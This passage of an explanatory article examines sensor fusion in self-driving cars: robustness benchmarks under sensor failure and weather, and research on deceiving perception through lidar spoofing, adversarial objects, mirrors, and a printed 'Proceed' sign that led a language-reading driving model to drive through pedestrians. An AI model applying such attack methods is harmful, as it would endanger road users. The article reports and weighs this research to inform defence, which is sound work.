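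The software could respond to a conflict by slowing a little and waiting for more scans. The detectors disagreed about the nuScenes objects too often for it to do this every time, so it has to resolve most conflicts by weighting and respond cautiously only to those in the car's path. A camera-only car has no conflicts between sensor types, so it cannot use them as a reason to slow down. In October 2026 Musk said that hard-to-see pets were limiting Tesla's robotaxi service at night (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). If the cameras miss a grey cat on grey asphalt, no other type of sensor can contradict them.

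Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whom Electrek quotes, answered Musk that fusion is not a choice between two sensors, because each has a margin of error and combining them reduces it. That is true of the 46 and 50 metre readings. Combining them helps less with a phantom, because one sensor is wrong and averaging does not fix it. The software then has to account for when each sensor tends to fail. In principle, an extra sensor cannot make an ideal system worse, since the system could give it a weight of zero. A real network with limited training data can get the weights wrong, so Musk's objection applies to badly built fusion but not to fusion in general.

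Musk also claimed that Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways" because of sensor contention. Electrek pointed out that the cars were already carrying employees, without a driver, on freeways in three metropolitan areas. By February 2026, Waymo listed "an expanding network of freeways" among the places where its cars had driven themselves.

### Waymo's fusion and its path checker

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, has said that the company fuses the data from its sensors instead of switching between them, according to Antoine Buteau's summary of a podcast interview. Each type of sensor has its own network, called an encoder, that turns raw readings into features. A dirty camera therefore cannot distort the lidar's features at this stage, but it can still affect the result once the system merges the camera and lidar features.

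Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Sensor Fusion Encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects with information about what they are, along with embeddings, which are learned numerical summaries of the scene. A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, runs alongside it and uses camera data to interpret unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, this model can suggest another route. Both feed a World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. The diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the decoder receiving the embeddings as well as the objects, so evidence too faint to put an object on the list may still influence the path.

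Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a custom chip for early processing that takes in the raw streams from all three kinds of sensor, uses successive frames to reduce noise in dark images, and runs fusion networks. The car's two computers normally run in parallel. They presumably use the same networks, in which case the second would not correct a wrong weighting of the sensors in the first.

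After the decoder, a separate safety system checks each proposed path. Waymo calls it "a hard backstop" and cites it as a reason not to use a single network that turns pixels directly into steering. It can reject a path that demands an impossible turn, runs a red light or passes too close to a detected cyclist. This guards against planning errors in scenes the car has perceived correctly.

The layer checks planned paths, but it seems to depend at least partly on the same fused perception as the paths themselves. Waymo says that the World Decoder also produces signals for validating paths, and neither of its posts describes a second set of detections for the check. If a washed-out camera caused the fused perception to miss a pedestrian, the check would probably miss the pedestrian too.

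## How well does combined perception work when a sensor is damaged or blinded?

A car whose lidar stops working should still perceive at least as well as a car that has only cameras, but many research systems do much worse. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) compared seven detectors that combine camera and lidar data. With both sensors working, they scored between 66.8 and 70.9 out of 100 on a standard test. Without the lidar data, none scored above 0.1, even though every camera was working. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same recordings.

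### How researchers damage a sensor

Researchers usually simulate sensor failures by corrupting data from recorded drives. Many use nuScenes, which has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam lidar. Another common choice is KITTI, an older dataset with lidar and front-facing cameras.

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Occluded nuScenes* how their software simulates sensor damage. To imitate dirt on a lens, it divides each picture into a 10 by 10 grid and scatters patches over it at an opacity of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, for light, moderate or heavy dirt. To imitate water, it smears the picture in one direction and adds droplets. It can also switch off one of the five radars, delete a chosen share of the lidar points, or remove every lidar point in a 60-degree wedge ahead of the car. The labels for the real objects stay the same, so researchers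 can compare a detector's results on the damaged and undamaged versions. BEVFusion, a widely used detector, scored 56.6 on the undamaged data and 48.6 on the damaged data.

Standard benchmarks specify how to damage sensor data so that different teams can run the same tests. An early one, nuScenes-R (2023), removes a sensor or narrows its view. MultiCorrupt (2024) applies ten kinds of damage at three severities, which *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes as ranging from mild noise to extreme failure. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C simulate fog, snow, rain, glare, blur, sensor noise and misalignment. They define 27 kinds of damage, each at five severities, according to *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

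### Mean average precision

The usual score is mean average precision, or mAP. Suppose the recordings contain four pedestrians and a detector makes four reports, ranked by its confidence. The first, second and fourth reports are of real pedestrians, and the third is of a shadow. Precision is the share of reports so far that are correct, so it is 100% when the detector finds the first pedestrian, 100% at the second and 75% at the third. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, which counts as 0%. The average of these four figures, about 69%, is the detector's average precision for pedestrians. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes of object, of which nuScenes uses ten.

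A detection counts as correct only if its position is close enough to the object's true position. In nuScenes, researchers calculate the score with four distance limits, from half a metre to 4 metres, and average the results. A detector loses points for missed objects, false alarms and poor distance estimates. Poor distance estimates explain much of the gap in scores between camera-only detectors and those with lidar.

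### Why a network comes to depend on lidar

The seven detectors performed much better without their cameras than without their lidar. BEVFusion scored 66.9 with both sensors, 56.2 without cameras and 0.0 without lidar.

The distance example from the discussion of sensor fusion shows how this can happen. The formula gave the lidar's reading 2,500 times as much weight as the camera's estimate of 50 metres. If the lidar failed and returned a reading of zero, and the weights did not change, the formula would place the pedestrian 2 centimetres from the car.

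A neural network trained on undamaged recordings can end up in a similar position. Training adjusts the network wherever it makes errors, and because lidar gives accurate positions from the start, the camera part of the network has fewer errors to learn from. The lidar data is also never missing during training, so training does not discourage the network from depending on it. Researchers call this modality dominance. When the lidar data disappears, the later layers of the network receive a combination of numbers unlike any in their training and can no longer use the good camera data.

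Some detectors also use lidar points to place the camera's features on the overhead grid. Zhang and colleagues built a detector with two routes for the camera data, one that uses lidar for this step and one that does not. When they removed the lidar data, the detector scored 0.0 using only the first route and 31.6 using only the second.

### Training with missing sensors

One remedy, modality dropout, removes one sensor's data at random during training so that the network learns to work without it. On its own, it worked badly for BEVFusion. The score without lidar rose from 0.0 to 12.1, but the score with both sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1, and the score without cameras fell from 56.2 to 44.1.

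Zhang and colleagues train their two-route method, Grace-BEV, in stages to handle missing sensor data. They first train the camera route that doesn't need lidar, using no lidar data, so that it becomes a usable detector on its own. They then freeze both routes and train the parts that combine them, using complete data half the time, no lidar a quarter of the time and no cameras a quarter of the time. Finally, they train everything together on the same mix, making only very small adjustments. When they trained the whole system at once instead, it scored 4.8 without lidar.

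| Data available | BEVFusion | BEVFusion with Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Cameras only (lidar lost) | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| Lidar only (cameras lost) | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Cameras, and lidar with 4 of its 32 beams | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| Cameras, and lidar covering only the 120 degrees ahead | 20.2 | 41.1 |

The method adds about 3% to the size of the network and almost nothing to its running time. Without lidar, though, it performs only as well as a camera-only detector, at less than half its normal score. Some larger detectors do better. MEFormer, for example, is about twice the size and scored 41.0 without lidar.

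Zhang and colleagues also varied the mix of simulated failures. For each row of the next table, half the training data was complete and half was missing one sensor.

| Training without lidar | Training without cameras | Score with both sensors | Score without lidar | Score without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
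| 40% | 10% | 68.1 | 31.5 | 53.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

The mix of sensor failures in training largely decides which failures the detector can handle. A detector that never trained without lidar scored 5.2 when the lidar failed. One that trained only for lidar failure scored 34.8 without cameras, well below the 56.2 of the ordinary BEVFusion, so preparing for one failure made it more vulnerable to the other. With both sensors working, the detectors' scores differ by less than one point, so a test on undamaged data would not reveal these weaknesses. Engineers can train only for failures they think of, and they can easily choose the wrong ones.

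### Separate branches and reliability weights

Grace-BEV keeps its two camera routes separate until late in the process, and a small network called a router sets the weight of each. The lidar-guided route gets a weight of 0.81 on average when everything works and still gets about 0.49 when the lidar is gone, even though it is then useless on its own. Zhang and colleagues note that the router's output is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability, so a car could not use it as a fault warning.

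In *Weather-Conditioned Branch Routing for Robust LiDAR-Radar 3D Object Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a detector with a lidar branch, a radar branch and a fused branch, and a router that blends them to suit the weather. In early trials the router soon gave almost all the weight to the fused branch. To counter this, the researchers guaranteed every branch at least a tenth of the weight and also trained the system to identify the weather. The weather estimate comes partly from a camera, which the same weather may have blinded.

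Another approach, which Tao and colleagues also take, is to estimate reliability for each small part of a sensor's view, so the network has to learn what damage looks like. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to a detector that already combined lidar and imaging radar. The detector scored 78.6. When the network learned reliability weights from the detection results alone, the score fell to 76.4. They then labelled each recording as clear, partly blocked or fully blocked, and used the labels to teach the network which camera features agreed with the lidar and radar. This raised the score to 80.2, and allowing for small calibration errors raised it to 82.0.

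### Damaged sensors that keep transmitting

A sensor in fog or with a dirty cover usually keeps sending data. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Repair Before You Fuse* by adding small networks to a finished detector, which they leave unchanged. These networks correct the camera and lidar features just before the detector uses them. At first they leave the features unchanged, so the detector starts with exactly its original performance. The researchers then train the networks on damaged data, using the detector's errors as a guide.

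In tests of car detection on KITTI-C, with 20 kinds of damage at five severities, the method raised the average score from 73.65 to 77.01. The score on undamaged data stayed about the same (85.92 before and 86.02 after). The gains were largest in simulated weather.

| Condition | Original detector | With repair networks |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 62.2 |
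| Fog | 45.1 | 60.3 |
| Moving objects smeared | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Average of all 20 kinds of damage | 73.7 | 77.0 |

Most of the improvement came from repairing the camera features, which alone raised the average to 76.39. The method does not help when the lidar is lost completely, because there is no lidar data left to repair. In a test on nuScenes, the score without lidar fell from 42.40 to 42.08.

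The averages overstate how robust the original detector is. Fifteen of the 20 kinds of damage lowered its score by less than 6 points each, but snow lowered it by more than 50. The same caution applies to the average in *MambaFusion*, which reports 68.5 on damaged nuScenes data against 74.9 on undamaged data. Its detector kept at least 99% of its score under several kinds of lidar data loss, but snow was a weak point.

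*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that damage to both the cameras and the lidar was worse than damage to only one of them for every detector it tested. A snowstorm can affect both at once, so tests that damage a single sensor probably understate the effect of bad weather.

### Driving with damaged sensors

A fall in a detection score doesn't directly show how much worse a car would drive. Tao and colleagues tested their network by having it drive 36 routes, averaging 1.5 kilometres, in the CARLA simulator. They applied a fault to every frame of each route, such as mud on the lens, motion blur or a blocked wedge of the lidar's view.

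The driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. In CARLA's standard scoring, hitting a pedestrian halves that factor.

| Damaged sensor | Car with only the damaged sensor | Both sensors, equal weights | TransFuser (learned weights) | Reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 18.4 | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
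| Lidar | 16.8 | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | – | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

TransFuser is an established driving network that learns how to combine the two sensors but does not estimate whether they are working. Weighting the sensors by their estimated reliability scored 8.5 to 13.7 points higher than TransFuser, with the largest gain when both sensors were damaged. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because there were only three runs, and scores varied by about 5 to 7 points between them. When the sensors were weighted equally, adding a working sensor to a damaged one gave no improvement.

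Even the best system drove badly with a damaged camera. It completed 91% of the distance with an average infraction factor of 0.51, roughly equivalent to hitting one pedestrian per route. The comparison has no tests with undamaged sensors, so it is unclear how much of the poor driving was due to the damage.

The researchers drew the test faults from the 13 they had used in training, although the routes were new and some faults were more severe. The network detected some faults much better than others. A dead camera raised its estimate of camera uncertainty 37-fold, but a shift in the camera's colours raised it by only 10%. When a sensor lost its signal completely, the network could no longer identify which areas were reliable, and Tao and colleagues suggest combining it with a separate check on the sensor's health.

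### Is artificial weather realistic?

Results in artificial weather depend heavily on how researchers simulate it, so a claim that a detector handles snow means little without those details. Thai and colleagues list a published score of 62.8 for BEVFusion in the artificial snow of nuScenes-C, averaged over five severities. Zhang and colleagues also tested BEVFusion in snow, using settings from the same benchmark, and their scores fall from 59.4 at the mildest level to 0.5 at the most severe, with an average of 28.8. In fog, their score is higher than the published one, at 60.0 compared with 54.1.

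*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested many networks that label every pixel of a camera image, first on artificially damaged pictures and then on real pictures taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The average score over all the artificial damage had a correlation of 0.76 with the real results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.87 for snow alone but only 0.35 for fog, and it was 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Artificial frost predicted the results in real fog better than artificial fog did.

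These correlations show whether artificial tests rank networks correctly, but not whether a network that scores 50 in artificial snow would score 50 in real snow. The study also covered only cameras and used general-purpose image effects. Simulations based on the physics of fog may be more realistic.

### Tests in real weather

Real recordings of bad weather are scarce. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) attributes this to collection costs and unpredictable weather. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides 7,527 frames recorded by a real lidar in real droplets, but a machine produced the fog, and the objects were nearby vehicles.

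Park and colleagues ran their tests on K-Radar, a collection of real drives in fog, rain, sleet and snow, recorded with cameras, lidar and imaging radar. Their baseline detector, which used lidar and radar but no camera, had the following scores for saloon cars.

| Real weather | Lidar and radar | With camera and reliability weights |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.8 | 82.0 |
| Fog | 89.7 | 93.9 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 82.6 |
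| Sleet | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Light snow | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| Heavy snow | 53.8 | 60.4 |

Sleet and heavy snow made detection harder, even with radar. The researchers also sorted the recordings by how much of the camera's view was blocked. When snow, rain or fog blocked it completely, adding the camera without reliability weights lowered one detector's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and a second detector's from 38.8 to 25.4. These drops, measured on real roads, are the harm that Musk attributed to extra sensors. With reliability weights, the blinded camera did almost no harm, and the scores were 59.0 and 38.4. When the view was only partly blocked, adding the camera with reliability weights raised the first detector's score from 78.4 to 82.1.

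The table also shows better car detection in fog than in normal weather, but this is more likely because the foggy drives took place on different roads with different traffic than because fog helps. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five lidar detectors on 4,100 labelled frames from snowy roads in Michigan and similarly found that average precision rose as the snowfall got heavier. Removing the snowflakes from the data improved the scores, so the falling snow did hurt detection, but the upward trend remained.

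The cars in the frames with heavier snow returned more lidar points, which made them easier to detect. Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on a car makes it larger and turns its shiny surface matt, so more laser light returns to the sensor, but they have not yet tested this. Simulations usually add snowflakes to the air and leave the cars clean, so they would miss such an effect.

Simulation lets researchers change the weather while keeping everything else the same, but the results depend on their assumptions. Panwar and colleagues chose to leave the radar data in their simulated fog undamaged, so their dataset cannot show how much real fog or wet covers would reduce radar's contribution.

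Pedestrians are largely missing from these tests. The snow results from Michigan cover only cars, the K-Radar results cover only saloons, and the simulated fog dataset does not yet label pedestrians or cyclists. A person is smaller than a car and returns fewer lidar points, so the scores for cars are probably a poor guide to how well a system would detect a pedestrian in real fog.

### Detection scores and crashes

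A 10-point drop in mAP does not necessarily mean more crashes. The score gives a parked car behind the vehicle the same weight as a car braking in front of it, and traffic cones count as much as pedestrians. It also combines results at many confidence thresholds, while a car on the road has to use a particular one. Most of these tests score each moment separately, so a tracker gets no credit for keeping track of a pedestrian through a brief gap in the data. Even a car whose score falls to zero may avoid a crash if it detects that its lidar has failed and stops safely.

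The opposite error is also possible, since a detector can have a high score and still miss a relevant pedestrian. The nuScenes validation set, which Zhang and colleagues used, has 150 scenes, or 50 minutes of driving. By the rough estimate given earlier, a robotaxi should miss no more than about one relevant pedestrian in 150,000. Fifty minutes of recordings contain far too few people to measure a rate that low, whether or not the sensors are damaged.

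## Can misleading objects or deliberate attacks fool several sensors at once?

A sensor in perfect condition can mislead the car when something on the road looks like something else. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Daniel Rosenband, who leads Waymo's work on computing hardware, showed a red balloon that software had mistaken for a red traffic light. According to ASCII.jp, Google's Gemini model apparently still cannot tell whether it is a balloon or a traffic light.

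Lidar solves part of the problem of balloons being mistaken for traffic lights. At 50 metres, the lidar on the Boreas research car would place about five points on a balloon 30 centimetres across, probably enough to show that it is nearer than the signal. The software could then rule out the balloon and look for the real signal with the camera. If the balloon covers the lamps, no sensor on the car can detect their colour, and the car has to slow down until its view changes. Mistaking the balloon for a red light makes the car stop unnecessarily, but a green balloon in front of a red light would be more dangerous.

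### Pictures, walls and reflections

In May 2026 several drivers in Macon, Missouri, called the police after mistaking a life-size picture on the rear doors of a moving lorry for a man standing in the back, according to Jalopnik's *Drivers Call Cops After Being Fooled By A Sticker*. A neural network that interprets camera images could make the same mistake. Lidar would measure the picture as a flat surface, whereas a real man standing among boxes would produce points at several depths.

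That evidence settles the matter only if the software gives it enough weight. Suppose the camera network gives a 95% probability of a person and the lidar network gives 10%. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are still about 2 to 1 in favour of a person, and the car might brake hard behind a lorry that is moving normally.

Lidar gives clearer evidence when someone paints a road on a wall. A Jalopnik article describes a 2025 test in which a Tesla using driver assistance drove into such a wall, and a Glasgow crash in which a driver apparently mistook a mural for a tunnel. Lidar would detect a dense set of points across the whole lane. Radar would also get an echo from a brick wall, but older car radars might discard it because the wall is stationary.

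Repeated patterns cause errors in paired cameras. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black-and-white stripes can make a car or robot misjudge the distance to an obstacle. The software can match a stripe in one camera's picture with the neighbouring stripe in the other's, so it gets the shift between the two pictures wrong. With the cameras described earlier, an object 50 metres away shifts by 8.6 pixels. If the stripes are 4 pixels apart and the software is off by one stripe, it calculates either 34 or 94 metres. Ordinary railings can cause the same error. Lidar can correct the mistake because it measures distance directly.

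Mirrors and large panes of glass can mislead cameras and lidar in the same way. A laser pulse that hits a mirror continues to whatever the mirror reflects and returns by the same route. The lidar then places a reflected van behind the mirror, where the camera also shows it. Radar may also detect the van there, since the mirror's metal coating reflects radio waves. A detailed map could reveal the error by showing a building where the van appears to be. At other angles the lidar pulse never returns, and the missing echo conflicts with the camera image.

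### Deliberate attacks

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception published from 2019 to 2025. In most of them, researchers tried to hide a real object, create a false one or make the software mislabel something. Forty-one studies altered what a sensor receives, and only six attacked the stage where the software combines data from different sensors. Most of the tests used recorded data or simulation rather than physical trials.

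Attacks on cameras include printed patterns on signs or vehicles, projected light, and sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur the picture. An attacker can shine a laser at a lidar to add false points or drown out real echoes, and use radio signals against radar in a similar way. If the attack affects only one sensor, the others still provide correct data, but the software may not use it well. *AdvMTO* (2026) cites earlier work in which patterns aimed only at the camera also degraded detectors that combine camera and lidar.

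A physical object can affect a car's camera and lidar at once, because both observe it. Researchers have designed objects that neither the camera network nor the lidar network recognises, a deliberate form of common-cause failure. *AdvMTO* simulates both sensors' readings from a single model of the object. It also includes earlier frames, because many detectors use them to recover objects they miss in the current frame.

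False lidar points can sometimes pass a comparison with the camera. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) describes an attack that makes a nearby object seem closer or farther away without being noticed. The attack works because cameras measure distance poorly. If a real car is 50 metres away and the camera's typical error is 5 metres, false lidar points at 43 metres in the same direction are still consistent with the picture. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that combining camera and lidar had until then proved very robust against a wide range of attacks. The Duke researchers suggest that cars may also need cameras that measure depth, or data from other cars nearby.

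Printed instructions can mislead a driving model even when every sensor detects the sign correctly. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes tests at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on a model that interprets written language. A sign reading "Proceed" led the model to choose to drive through a crossing with pedestrians on it. The sign failed with black letters on neon green but worked with yellow letters on a darker green. The researchers used simulations and a miniature car, and Ismail does not think existing cars necessarily face this danger. A separate check like Waymo's, which rejects any path through a detected pedestrian, should help.

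Altered road signs also have limited effects. Ismail points out that even if a car misses a stop sign, it can still detect crossing traffic and brake. According to daily.dev, a 2025 study of commercial sign-recognition systems found that some published attacks worked every time against particular systems but did not generalise to others. One reason was that the systems store signs they have already recognised, so an attack that hides a sign in most frames may fail if the system recognises it once.

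### Attacks on camera-radar fusion

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five fusion designs on nuScenes recordings. Two of them, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN, estimate the distance to each part of the image. The researchers attacked already trained networks by altering one sensor's data at a time, without using any knowledge of the networks' internal workings.

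The researchers altered the front camera's pictures in eight ways. Three were general blurs, which resemble a dusty or dirty lens, and four were motion blurs, which smear the picture vertically, horizontally, outwards from a point or in a circle. The eighth imitated an extra lens in front of the camera that magnifies or shrinks part of the scene. They also altered the radar data in three ways, by giving points the wrong distance, adding ghost points or removing real ones.

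The table gives some results for CRN and for Cam&mmWave, the distance estimator whose error rose most under vertical motion blur. The general blur is Gaussian.

| Alteration | CRN's mAP, before and after | Cam&mmWave's average distance error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: weakest general blur | 47.3 → 44.2 | 2.0 → 4.0 m |
| Camera: strongest general blur | 47.3 → 35.3 | 2.0 → 10.5 m |
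| Camera: weakest vertical motion blur | 47.3 → 40.7 | 2.0 → 7.2 m |
| Camera: strongest vertical motion blur | 47.3 → 35.4 | 2.0 → 10.4 m |
| Camera: strongest lens distortion | 47.3 → 36.6 | 2.0 → 7.7 m |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 57.5 → 53.0 | 2.0 → 2.3 m |
| Radar: 50% more points, all ghosts | 57.5 → 53.7 | 2.0 → 2.1 m |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | 57.5 → 55.9 | 2.0 → 2.1 m |

CRN started from different scores in the camera and radar tests, so only the sizes of the drops are comparable. The strongest blurs cut both object detectors' scores by about a quarter, and medium blurs often lowered them nearly as much. The radar alterations had small effects, and adding 10% more ghost points raised the detectors' scores slightly.

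Zhou and colleagues conclude that fusion does not by itself guarantee robustness. They attribute the difference to the designs' reliance on the camera, which supplies a dense image, while the nuScenes radars supply scattered points. The object detectors commonly find candidate objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match one. This discards most ghost points, but presumably also discards a genuine echo from a pedestrian whom the blurred camera has missed, so the radar cannot act as a backup.

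The comparison between sensors is less certain than the drops in score, because there is no common scale for comparing a heavy blur with the loss of 70% of the radar points. The tests also had no camera-only detector for comparison, so they do not show how much the radar helped when the picture was blurred. None of the five designs used lidar. The camera-lidar detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested depended on lidar instead, and their scores fell almost to zero without it. In both cases, losing the dominant sensor did the most damage.

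### Lidar attacks on a moving car

Most physical lidar attacks before 2025 took place in laboratories or against very slow vehicles. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested an attack on a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour (37 miles an hour) on a private road. A roadside device located the car's lidar from about 110 metres away, tracked it and masked its echoes with laser pulses. A person drove the car, and the test pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane.

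The researchers tested two fairly recent lidars in this way. The Hesai AT128 uses pulse fingerprinting, which helps it distinguish its own pulses from those of other lidars. Earlier removal attacks worked poorly against fingerprinting, so the researchers developed an adapted version. The table gives results at 60 kilometres an hour. It includes detection without the attack because the software also missed the pedestrian in some of those scans.

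| Distance from car to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: detected without attack | Livox Horizon: attack success | Hesai AT128: detected without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car at this speed needs about 31 metres to stop. The attack on the Livox lidar therefore still worked past the point where the car had to start braking. The attack's success rate did not fall noticeably as the car went faster.

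The result for the AT128 is weaker. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack, so the 50% success rate doesn't show that the attack had any effect at that distance. Sato and colleagues attribute the fall in success at short range mainly to their device sometimes failing to detect the lidar's own pulses.

They also tested a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program, with an older Velodyne lidar. At 5 kilometres an hour, it crashed into an inflatable model of a car that the attack had hidden. In another test, at up to 15 kilometres an hour, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. Creating such false walls requires the lidar to have a predictable scanning pattern, which many newer lidars avoid by varying the timing of their pulses.

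The sensing effect therefore carries over to a car at city speeds, but the researchers demonstrated a crash only at walking pace and with obstacle detection based on lidar. A robotaxi would also have cameras and radar. According to *SoK* (2025), a separate review with the same short title, hidden lidar points lead to a collision only if the lidar dominates the fusion and the attack continues without much interruption while the car is close to the object. Sato and colleagues think attacks on public roads are technically possible, though their equipment is costly. Before publishing, they warned companies that use lidar.

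### Checking one sensor against another

If an attack affects only one sensor, the car can compare it with the rest. Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the difference between two distance estimates by the sum of their typical errors. For the earlier readings of 50 and 46 metres, the result is 4/5.1, or 0.8, an ordinary disagreement. Replacing the 46-metre reading with a false one of 20 metres would give 5.9 and should raise an alarm. An attacker who shifts the reading by only a few metres would pass this check, as in the Duke attack.

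Sensors also disagree when there is no attack, which limits how useful a check for disagreement can be. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which studies mirrors that hide objects from lidar or create false ones, notes that these checks assume conflicts between sensors are rare. Darkness and blocked views cause conflicts regularly, and in the Queen Mary tests 31% of the objects were found by only one of the two detectors. As an invented example, suppose an attacker targets one trip in a million and a check raises a false alarm on one normal trip in 10,000. The cars would then raise about 100 false alarms for every attack. If an alarm made the car stop in traffic, the false alarms could be more dangerous overall than the attacks.

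A disagreement between sensors also doesn't show which one is faulty. Zhou and colleagues propose comparing each sensor's reading with a prediction based on the previous few moments. If the road was empty and one sensor suddenly reports a wall 20 metres ahead, that sensor is suspect. But a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vans also appears suddenly, and a car that distrusted every sudden detection would react to her too late.

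Experiments give some support to checking lidar against a sensor that does not observe the road. False lidar points can hide objects, and they can also mislead a car about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in tests on real ground vehicles with three common positioning programs. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) compares the lidar's estimate of the car's movement with one from its motion sensors, and reports that this detects the attacks accurately and limits the position error. This check would not reveal a false pedestrian, because motion sensors measure only the car's own movement.

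A car that uses reliability estimates doesn't need to identify the type of attack, only how far to trust each sensor. In tests by Park and colleagues, these estimates helped when real snow and rain blocked cameras. Deliberate attacks are harder to handle, because a sensor can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend combining the estimates with comparisons between sensors, and testing them on alterations absent from training.

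For severe attacks, Zhou and colleagues propose switching to a path through the network that relies mainly on the unaffected sensor. This works only if that sensor can do the task, and radar, for example, cannot read a traffic light. An attacker might also try to trigger the switch to make the car stop relying on a working camera. Zhou and colleagues have not tested these design ideas, and the wider evidence is also limited. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of their 48 studies proposed defences based on several sensors, often without testing whether the fusion could handle the attack.

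Some defences work within the sensor. Sato and colleagues recommend newer lidars with stronger timing variation and fingerprinting, but more complex fingerprints would need more laser power, which eye-safety limits restrict. They also think a car could easily recognise the scattered points left by their removal attack, and that slowing down would probably reduce the harm.

### Attacks on cars in service

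There appears to be no public record of anyone using a laser or radio device to deceive a self-driving car in normal service. The attacks that Khan and colleagues review come from research studies. A real attack could go unnoticed, though, because a company might record sudden braking for a false object as an ordinary false alarm.

The attacks on record are much cruder. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police link one man to at least 30 incidents since Waymo began driverless service in Denver in September 2026. He has reportedly thrown eggs at the cars and blocked them with traffic cones and his own car. Waymo has had to take cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them. Egg on the roof could cover a camera and a lidar at the same time.

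Other attackers have damaged cars directly. Protesters in Los Angeles set fire to at least five Waymo cars in June 2025 (Ticong, 2025, *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests*). In July 2026, police arrested a man who had climbed onto a Waymo and pulled parts out of its roof (International Business Times, *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*).

People can also stop a car by standing close to it. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man in San Francisco who punched the windows of a Waymo for about six minutes with three passengers inside. The car stayed still because he was too close, and it drove off when he stepped away.

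## What should the car do when it cannot see well enough?

Egg on a camera, thick fog and low sun all leave a self-driving car with less information than it needs. The car must first notice that its sensing has become too poor to rely on, which engineers call degradation detection. Otherwise, it will drive on at its usual speed. Once it has noticed, it has to judge whether it can still drive safely, and respond by slowing down, relying on other sensors, stopping or alerting a human.

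### A blinded camera and an empty road

Detection software lists the objects it finds, so the list is empty both when the motorway is clear and when dust hides a stationary van 80 metres ahead.

Some camera failures are easy to notice, such as black frames from a dead camera or a patch of pure white from direct sun. Fog and dust are harder to notice because they remove contrast gradually, starting with distant objects. Lane markings 15 metres ahead may stay sharp after everything beyond 60 metres has faded, so software that only follows the lane gets little sign of the problem.

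The car can judge visibility by looking for things it should be able to see. If its map places a road sign 150 metres ahead but the camera doesn't detect the sign until it is 50 metres away, visibility is poor. Visibility may also be poor if a vehicle the car is tracking disappears from the camera image without leaving the lane, but this check misses vehicles that the camera never detected.

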